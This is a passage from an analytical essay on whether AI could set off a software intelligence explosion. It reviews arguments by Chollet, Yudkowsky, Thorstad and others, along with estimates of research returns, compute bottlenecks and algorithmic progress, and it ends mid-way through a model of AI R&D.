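François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network software, made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body and surroundings as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have known perhaps a few thousand words and would never have learned to read. He compared making a brain more powerful without changing its surroundings to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

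Chollet concluded that a superhuman AI wouldn't gain exceptional power over the world, because people with exceptionally high IQs don't. He also concluded that no AI could build a better AI by itself, "no more than any of us can", because it takes a whole civilisation to build a superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He mainly argued that Chollet's reasoning would also rule out things that have happened. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, yet humans became far more capable. He also argued that we can't learn much about AI from the limits of the cleverest people, because all human brains are so similar. Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's, or 10,000 times as fast.

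His other example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed what human players had worked out over generations, which no person could have done alone. So a single system can sometimes get much further than a civilisation.

Yudkowsky accepted that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but he saw no reason why it should need a lot. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, with access to computers but not to new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that their progress might be 50 times as fast, so their surroundings would limit them to a small part of the benefit of thinking faster, but the speedup would still be enormous.

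Go is an unusually favourable example. A program can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, and the rules always determine who won. Some AI research is similar, such as making training code run faster, which Anthropic's models have become very good at. Other research requires training a large model to find out whether an idea works. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a counterexample to a claim about all problems, but it doesn't show how much of AI research resembles Go.

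A program that became better at playing Go didn't become any better at designing Go programs. Walsh considers this gap between doing a task and improving the systems that do it one of the strongest arguments against a singularity. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people still had to do the work of improving them. The gap is smaller now, because models that write code can work on the code that trains other models.

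Chollet also claimed that science is already a self-improving system, since better science produces better tools for doing science, but that its progress is still roughly linear. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history, but blamed human bureaucracy for the linear progress.

Bureaucracy does not explain the slowdown very convincingly, because research productivity also fell in the chip industry, where competing companies had strong reasons to make their research efficient. But Chollet's evidence is also weak, because there is no agreed unit for comparing one half-century of physics with another. Someone who ranked the discoveries differently could find that progress had accelerated or slowed.

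Chollet went further and denied that any complex system in the real world grows exponentially. Yudkowsky replied that world economic output does, and that people have kept finding ways around shortages that might have stopped it. His example refutes the general claim, but it doesn't show that feedback from ideas alone would sustain exponential growth, because the population and the amount of research grew along with the economy.

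### Nothing grows for ever

World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead. Thorstad uses this example to argue that rapid growth at one time is poor evidence of rapid growth later. People who predict an intelligence explosion have to show that growth would continue while intelligence increased by several orders of magnitude.

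Thorstad thinks Chalmers fails to show this. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that Turing was only somewhat better at design, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also doubts that the difference in design ability was small, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but were much worse at designing computers.

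Walsh lists reasons why growth might have to stop. Physical laws limit any machine. Intelligence might also have limits that arise from its complexity, much as people seem able to maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. And the difficulty of some problems grows so quickly with their size that even exponentially faster computers can't keep up. Walsh acknowledges that AI systems often find good approximate solutions to such problems. He sees little reason to assume that the limit is far above human intelligence, though he doesn't claim that we are close to it.

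Yudkowsky agrees that growth must end eventually, if only because an AI would run out of atoms. He replies that a process with a limit can still be dangerous, just as a supernova isn't infinitely hot but would kill anyone near it. Both positions depend on how far away the limit is, and neither Walsh nor Yudkowsky has an estimate.

Thorstad reasonably demands strong evidence for the claim he is attacking, that machines will end up as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. The claim that AI progress will accelerate for a few years and then slow down needs much less evidence. It is also compatible with the history of population growth, which accelerated for a long time before it slowed.

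### What can a test with a maximum score show?

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that recent AI progress already refutes the idea of an intelligence explosion. By his figures, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He reasons that if AI were improving itself, each gain should take less effort than the last.

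But no model can score more than 100 per cent on MMLU. Once a model scores 90, later models can add at most 10 points in total, however capable they become. Yearly gains must therefore shrink as scores approach the maximum. The table shows two imaginary series of models that both start at 48.4 per cent.

| Yearly fall in the number of errors | Yearly gains, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 31% every year | 16.1, 11.1, 7.6, 5.2, 3.6 |
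| 30%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% | 15.5, 12.6, 9.4, 6.3, 3.9 |

The top row has the same first and last gains as El Louadi's data, although the models improve at a steady rate. In the bottom row, the models improve faster every year, but the gains still shrink. We therefore can't tell from the fall from 16.1 to 3.6 points whether progress was slowing, steady or accelerating.

MMLU would be better evidence if scores had stopped rising at, say, 60 per cent, with plenty of room to improve. To follow progress further, researchers need harder tests or measures without a fixed maximum. Field and colleagues note that METR introduced one such measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete, to deal with this problem.

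The spending figures are more informative, since they suggest progress has become more expensive. But progress in chips also became more expensive, and an intelligence explosion doesn't require each gain to take less effort. In the example of chips that design chips, every doubling took more research than the last but less time.

El Louadi also writes that people, not models, came up with every major advance in AI architecture between 2023 and 2025. If so, his figures show what progress required when people did the research, but can't show what would happen if AI did it. His claim that self-improvement experiments stalled after one or two rounds is more relevant. It is evidence that sustained self-improvement had not begun by November 2025, but not that later systems would stall too.

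Finally, he presents a graph in which AI progress follows a smooth line from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. He calculated the line from the growth in computing power used for training, using a standard formula for how much additional computing power improves a model, rather than from the measured performance of AI models. As he explains, the line is straight because of those inputs. It would have looked the same if an AI had begun to discover much better algorithms during those years.

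## How large have the returns to AI software research been?

Dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of the returns to research, r. The result was about 5 for computer chips and about 0.4 for the whole US economy. Researchers have made the same calculation for several kinds of software, and a few have tried more careful methods. The central estimates that Tadepalli collected all lie between 0.8 and 4. With AI doing all the research on fixed hardware, progress would accelerate if r were above 1. Most of the central estimates are above 1 and one is below, but the uncertainty ranges around most of them include values both above and below 1.

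### Dividing one growth rate by another

The standard equation gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, as

(dA/dt) / A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

More research effort, R, raises the growth rate, and a higher level of efficiency lowers it. If growth has been steady, the two effects must have cancelled out, so R^λ and A^β must have risen at the same rate. The growth rate of R^λ is λ times that of R, and the growth rate of A^β is β times that of A. Therefore

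λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

Both growth rates have to be continuously compounded, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency triples but effort only doubles, efficiency goes through 1.58 doublings a year and effort goes through one, so r is about 1.6, not the 1.5 you would get by dividing 3 by 2.

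The method also gives the wrong answer if growth has not been steady. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so the true r is 0.5. For years, effort has quadrupled annually and efficiency has doubled. Then hiring slows, and effort only doubles each year. Efficiency growth falls gradually towards its new steady rate, so in the first year efficiency still rises by 83 per cent and the division gives an r of 0.87. The estimate falls to 0.71 in the second year and 0.56 in the fifth, which is still too high.

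A hiring boom causes the opposite error. If effort had been doubling every year and suddenly began to quadruple, the division would give 0.29 for the first year. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown very fast since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so estimates that use recent staff growth may be too low.

### Why chess gives both 2.4 and 0.8

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show how large the error can be, using data on the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They measured efficiency by converting the rise in the program's rating into the computing power that each new version saved. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a network of computers that tries out proposed changes to the program. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so simple division gives an r of about 2.4.

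They then fitted the standard equation to 255 measurements, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The best fit had a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which makes r about 0.83, a third of the first estimate. At those values, growth of 23 per cent a year in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year in the long run, so the 55 per cent that Stockfish achieved would not have lasted.

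This method can estimate λ and β separately because testing and efficiency did not rise in step. In the US economy, research effort and productivity nearly did. Their correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the two parameters. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research effort, as economists had measured it, had no effect on productivity. If it had some effect, r was about 0.25. The conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find therefore depends heavily on whether economists measured the right kind of effort.

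In chess, the evidence that effort speeds progress is statistically significant, but the link may not be causal. People may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case those ideas would explain both the extra tests and the faster progress.

The estimate of r also depends on how rating points are converted into efficiency. On the scale Erdil and colleagues used, a gain of 379 points is equivalent to about 14 times as much computing power. But when hippke tested two versions of Stockfish 379 points apart, the older one needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one. If hippke's figure held for the whole period, efficiency would have grown about 30 per cent faster than Erdil and colleagues estimated, and r would be nearly 1.1. So we can't be sure whether r is above or below 1 even in chess, which has the best data of any field in these studies.

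### High returns can go with slow progress

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one overall rate of progress each, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, and linear programming finds the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The growth in authors below is calculated by simple division, while r is a statistical estimate.

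| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Number of authors doubled every | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

SAT solvers have the highest r although they improved much more slowly than computer vision. Their efficiency doubled four times while the number of authors doubled once.

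The ranges are wide because a single rate of progress provides little information about r. Before using that observation, Erdil and colleagues gave r a 90 per cent range of 0.03 to 37. The observation narrowed the range a great deal, but only on the assumption that the standard equation is right, which can't be tested with one observation. Some of the observations are also rough. For example, the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers combines a finding that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware with the two-year doubling under Moore's law.

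### The published estimates for AI

Three analyses from 2025 applied these ideas to the prospect of AI doing AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range. Davidson and Thomas Houlden chose a central value for simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Ho and Whitfill wrote the third analysis, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The table gives the figures as Tadepalli lists them, with the chess estimate for comparison.

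| Estimate | Basis | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency doubling times in several fields, compared with growth in research inputs | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

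The ranges don't all mean the same thing. Tadepalli calculated the one for chess from the statistical error in the fit. Forethought's looks more like a deliberately wide assumption. Davidson and Houlden gave each parameter in their simulations a log-uniform distribution, and 1.2 is exactly the median of such a distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, since it is three times 0.4 and a third of 3.6.

The five results are also not independent. Davidson worked on two of the analyses, Anson Ho worked on two, and two are based on computer vision. Only the last row concerns language models, the kind of AI that now writes code for AI companies. It is also the only row with a range entirely above 1, which makes it the best single piece of evidence for accelerating returns. But Ho and Whitfill themselves describe the data and assumptions behind the debate as "shakier than most people realize".

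### How fast are AI algorithms improving?

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually estimate how much extra computing power should have raised capability and attribute the rest of the rise to algorithms. Their results depend on which part of AI development they study.

Tadepalli uses an estimate based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, as do Cunningham and colleagues. It covers pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which Cunningham and colleagues round to three. The 95 per cent range is 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. If staff grew 2.3-fold a year, that range alone would put r anywhere between 0.7 and 2.2. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 works out at about 2.5-fold a year over seven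 years.

Estimates for the whole development process are higher because they include the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or programmer. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.5-fold a year and another, by Ho, of tenfold. Ho's comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which says that many debates about AI depend on software progress but only a handful of people really understand it. Software progress has also become harder to measure because information about the computing power behind models released since 2024 is scarce.

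Forethought also uses a figure of tenfold a year, but for "effective compute", which combines better algorithms with more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. Dividing Forethought's figure by that growth leaves a gain of only 2- to 2.5-fold a year from algorithms.

**Better data.** If researchers credit algorithms with all the progress that computing power doesn't explain, they include gains from better training data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If efficiency appears to triple in a year but better data accounts for a 1.5-fold gain, algorithms improved only twofold. With 2.3-fold growth in staff, r then falls from 1.3 to 0.8.

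Whether to leave the data out depends on where it came from. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering bad text out of the training material is probably a one-off gain. They are more hopeful about the data used in later training, which AI systems might learn to produce themselves. Those gains could be part of the feedback loop, but the resources used to produce the data would then have to count as research effort.

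Most of these figures measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but how many AI researchers a data centre can support depends on how efficiently it can run them. Tadepalli therefore prefers a study of falling prices for using openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the study attributes a 3.2-fold gain a year to algorithms, with a 90 per cent range from 1.5 to 6.8. This estimate is close to the pretraining figure, but it is based on a small set of models released over less than two years.

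Raw prices have fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task and the level of performance. It would be a mistake to put those numbers into the formula for r, because they also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge. Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. Very roughly, using ten to a hundred times as much computing power for training makes a model about ten times cheaper to use. This moves cost from running the model to training it, so the saving doesn't show that algorithms have improved.

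### What counts as research effort?

The simplest measure of research input is the number of staff. Tadepalli puts its growth at the leading companies at about 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year. This is uncertain, because he gives Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI as 2.3-fold in one place and as "almost doubling" in another. If efficiency triples every year, r is about 1.3 with 2.3-fold growth and about 1.6 or a little more with "almost doubling".

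Research effort can also be measured narrowly or broadly. Erdil and colleagues point out that effort on chess programs could mean the people who work on the leading ones or everyone in the world who studies game-playing programs. A narrow measure usually grows faster in a new field because it starts from a smaller number. In AI, research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23 per cent a year, according to Tadepalli. With that measure, a threefold gain in efficiency gives an r of 5.3. The broad measure might be better if the leading companies relied mainly on ideas that others had published, rather than making most of the important advances themselves.

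Measuring research input by the number of researchers leaves out the computing power used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The rest went on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If experimental compute grew quickly, some of the progress credited to researchers came from running more experiments, and the estimate of r is too high.

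Cunningham and colleagues combine the growth rates of computing power and staff by weighting each by its share of research spending. Tadepalli does this with figures from Ho and Whitfill. Computing power accounts for about two-thirds of spending, and spending on it grew 3.7-fold a year, a continuously compounded rate of 1.3. Staff account for the other third and grew at a rate of 0.85. Total effort grew at a rate of 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, which is 3.2-fold a year.

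| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and experimental compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.47 | 1.09 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 2.00 |

In the top row, including experimental compute moves r from above 1 to below 1. The true drop may be larger, because the 3.7-fold figure measures spending, and a dollar buys more computing power every year. If it buys 1.3 times as much as a year earlier, the rate Tadepalli cites, effort grew about 3.8-fold and the r in the top row falls to 0.82. So a threefold gain in efficiency can imply an r of 0.8 or of more than 5, depending on who and what we count as research effort.

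Including experimental compute also raises the value r must reach, because AI labour is then only part of research effort. With labour at a third of spending and hardware fixed, r would have to exceed 3, and no row in the table reaches that. However, this assumes that today's spending shares show how much extra labour would help without extra hardware, and attempts to measure that effect have been inconclusive.

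### Would AI researchers get the same returns?

Tadepalli notes that AI did only a small share of the research behind these estimates. Using them to predict what AI researchers would achieve means assuming that r would stay the same when AI took over from humans.

The value of r could turn out higher. Erdil and colleagues mention that the next researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. If so, a company that doubles its staff doesn't double its research effort, and a calculation based on staff numbers underestimates r. Copies of a good AI researcher, by contrast, would all be equally good. But copies with the same training might keep having the same ideas, which would increase duplicated work and lower both λ and r.

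The growth rates also come from different periods. Much of the evidence on efficiency begins in 2012, while the staff figures begin in late 2022. If staff numbers grew more slowly before then, dividing the older efficiency growth by the newer staff growth underestimates r.

On this evidence, r for AI software could be somewhat below 1 or well above it. The two calibrations from autumn 2026, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Tadepalli, both put it close to 1. Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would advance if a million AI systems, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. Answering that with estimates from years in which staff numbers roughly doubled requires extrapolating very far.

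## Could computing power, data or human work hold the process back?

The returns to research, r, measure how progress responds when research effort as a whole increases. But AI systems that took over research would increase the amount of thinking far more than anything else research needs. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 50 days of that work four times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 days, so it goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 50 days, so it can't go more than twice as fast unless the rest speeds up too.

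In AI research, the unchanged half could be collecting data, waiting for a model to finish training, running experiments that need scarce computing power, or doing work that only people can do.

### How easily can thinking replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0, two inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. The table shows what happens to research effort if a laboratory gets more researchers, human or AI, but no more computing power for experiments. Effort starts at 1, with both inputs equally important.

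| σ | 4 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 2.25 | 30 | no limit |

The row for 0.5 follows the same arithmetic as the half-automated project. When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and the scarce input limits total output. When it is above 1, they call the inputs substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of experiments.

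Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for AI that can do all of a human researcher's work on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit when r is also above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher for this to happen, because only labour's share of research effort grows. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances (a β below 0). Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. Even with σ below 1, growth can accelerate for a while before research effort nears its ceiling.

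### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the decisions of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily use computing power in place of researchers should have bought far more of it per researcher. If pay doubles relative to the price of computing power, a company with a σ of 2 uses four times as much computing power per researcher, and one with a σ of 0 uses the same amount as before.

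Using a simple count of computing power, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, at 2.58. If that estimate is right, the two are strong substitutes, and a shortage of hardware would not stop a software intelligence explosion.

But a company's models grow, and tests of new ideas may have to grow with them. If computing power costs a tenth as much as before and each experiment needs 100 times as much of it, an experiment costs ten times as much. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried counting the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace them. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the economic model,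 but the margin of error includes zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless they could also run more large experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with parts of the data and with different assumptions.

| Data used | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
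| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another method for computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1, where hardware would eventually limit progress. It is close enough to 1 that the data can't rule out either possibility.

The larger problem is that nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they used for research. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. According to the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, which implies a very different ratio. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. But a constant ratio also means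 that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends on an input that Whitfill and Wu assumed was constant, and they warn that it "could be badly wrong".

The study favors neither model. The data on computing power are better than the data on experiments. But if counting computing power were the right approach, accounting for the size of training runs should have left the estimate of σ roughly unchanged, and instead it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The study covers so few companies and years, and estimates pay partly from job advertisements, that it doesn't show whether σ is above or below 1.

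### Cheaper experiments and smaller ones

A laboratory with plenty of thinkers and little hardware would probably change the way it works. Researchers could spend longer choosing which ideas to test, design each test to answer more questions, and use tests on small models to predict the results for large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a laboratory could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test.

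Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind would not be enough. Running a thousand times as many experiments would speed up research, but the number of experiments would still be limited, so the condition for an explosion would stay the same. To avoid the limit, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

According to *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025), how much testing intelligence can replace depends on the problem. If every possible design is an independent random draw, intelligence doesn't help, and researchers have to test designs one by one. If good designs follow a pattern, a better thinker can skip most of the tests. For example, suppose a thief is trying to open a lock with a three-digit code. If the lock gives no feedback until the whole code is right, even a clever thief needs about 500 attempts on average. If each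 dial clicks at the right digit, the thief needs at most 30.

Some AI methods can be developed on small models and then used in much larger ones. Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, came from work on NanoGPT, a small program that trains a model of GPT-2's size. Muon cut that model's training time by 21 per cent, and developers have since used it in much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). One success doesn't show how many other ideas would still work at that scale, or how many useful ideas would show no benefit in a small test.

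### Do better algorithms need more hardware?

Some improvements barely show in small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) concluded this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, while trying to find out which inventions had produced the gain in pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The study of 231 language models, which gave the gain of about 2.7-fold a year, put the total over that period at 22,000-fold.

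Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for inventions they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain only about a 76-fold gain, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

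Researchers found much of the missing gain when they compared models of different sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the gap kept widening at the same rate, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the computing power needed about 350-fold at the scale of 2023 models. Developers also learned to divide computing power better between larger models and more training data, which gave a further 3.7-fold reduction at that scale. With smaller improvements included, the total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of that total, measured logarithmically.

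Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress was far slower at a small scale. Algorithms for small training runs may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

So efficiency can appear to grow even when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as an old one in a small model, and its advantage doubles whenever the model's computing power rises tenfold. A company that uses the new method to train models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power will find it 2, 4 and 8 times as efficient as the old one. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. As developers train larger models of this kind, their efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

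In a software intelligence explosion, hardware stays fixed, so gains that depend on larger training runs would stop. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of training compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further adds nothing until the developer gets more hardware. Slower efficiency gains also lower estimates of r. If research effort grew 3.2-fold a year, a 2.1-fold yearly gain in efficiency gives r of about 0.64, compared with a little under 1 for a threefold gain.

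These figures rely on long extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Developers have also spent far less time finding good settings for large LSTMs than for Transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023, before developers relied heavily on the training methods behind today's reasoning models.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large models but suggest another reason for it. Companies were buying more hardware every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well with more hardware. They had little reason to look for ones that made the best use of a small training run, and nobody could test an algorithm that needed more hardware than anyone owned. If the amount of hardware stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for different algorithms, as universities with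 small budgets already do to some extent.

A public contest gives this explanation some support. Since May 2024, programmers have competed to train a model to a fixed, GPT-2-like standard as quickly as possible. By spring 2026 they had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, a 32-fold gain in about two years. Some of the records came from faster code rather than better learning methods, and others came from ideas that larger laboratories had already developed. But the gain is larger than the 20-fold that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for small-scale progress over a decade, so the slow progress they measured may partly reflect how little effort went into small models.

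### Data, waiting time and people

A shortage of data can also limit the gains from better algorithms, and developers who need ever larger collections of text may have to accept lower quality. Cunningham and colleagues report that the researchers who made the 22,000-fold estimate are more optimistic, arguing that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more from the same data, which reduces the need for more data.

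AI systems can produce their own training data for tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing a program that passes its tests or making a training run faster. For other skills, someone has to collect results from the world. An AI that learns to plan drug trials needs to find out whether the drugs worked, which can take years. A shortage of data might therefore slow progress in medicine or management while barely affecting AI research on algorithms.

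Training takes time as well as hardware. Suppose a laboratory spends one month designing each new model and three months training it. If AI does the design work in an hour, the cycle falls from four months to about three, and the laboratory produces models only a third faster. More efficient algorithms could shorten the training, but if efficiency doubles, the laboratory must choose between training an equally good model in six weeks and training a better one for the full three months. Training time is one source of the delay that Ord calls generation time, and it limits the pace of improvement even when r is high.

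Adding more researchers doesn't remove such waits, because some steps must follow others. Most growth models ignore this and assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers always make progress a thousand times as fast. An article published by Epoch AI calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into useful tasks, assign them at the same time and combine the results. If a project divides into at most 10,000 such tasks, a 10,001st researcher has nothing to do. According to the article, automated research should still produce a technological explosion, though perhaps a later one.

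People could be the scarce input too. AI systems might write and run experiments well but remain poor at judging which questions are worth asking, an ability that researchers call taste. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the effect of AI on any field depends on how many of the research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the whole. (Charles Jones, whose equation most of these models use, is a different economist.)

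The share of work left to people limits how much AI can speed up a project. If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project goes ten times as fast. At 99 per cent, it goes 100 times as fast. Progress can therefore be very rapid even with a human bottleneck, but further acceleration depends on whether AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks, as in Tadepalli's model.

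### When the easy part is finished

A growth spurt, in the sense that Cunningham and colleagues give the term, ends when AI has improved one part of a system so much that another part uses nearly all the computing power. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of two necessary parts, their computing costs add up, so overall efficiency A follows the formula

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If AI improves only A2, a 1 per cent rise in A2 raises A by A1/(A1 + A2) per cent. This increase is almost 1 per cent while A2 is much lower than A1, and it falls towards zero as A2 rises far above A1.

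The table shows one such spurt. A1 stays at 100, while A2 starts at 1 and keeps doubling. Each doubling of A2 takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

| Doubling of A2 | Time it takes, in months | Overall efficiency afterwards | Overall growth, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 3rd | 9.7 | 7 | 2.2-fold |
| 5th | 7.9 | 24 | 2.4-fold |
| 7th | 6.4 | 56 | 2-fold |
| 9th | 5.2 | 84 | 1.4-fold |

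Overall growth speeds up for the first few years and then slows, although A2, the part that AI works on, keeps improving faster and faster. Overall efficiency can never exceed 100. The assumption that A2 keeps accelerating is optimistic. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI's research ability depends on overall efficiency, so once that stops rising, AI also stops getting better at improving A2.

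A spurt can also end when the part that is improving reaches its own limit, such as the full capacity of a chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster. They expect it to help less with the basic design of models, where a test can require an expensive training run.

### Picking the low apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the search for ideas, comparing possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach any apple but pick slowly, while an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself) picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches.

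Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach. P is the money spent on people and M the money spent on agents, while p and a are the rates at which people and agents find apples that are still on the tree. The share of apples left is

h × e^(−pP − aM) + (1 − h) × e^(−pP)

The first term represents the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only people can pick. The table shows the share of apples left on the tree if agents can reach half of them and find those ten times as fast as people for the same money (h = 0.5, a = 1, p = 0.1).

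| Money spent | Agents only | People only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 units | 56% | 80% | 56% |
| 7 units | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 10 units | 50% | 37% | 25% |

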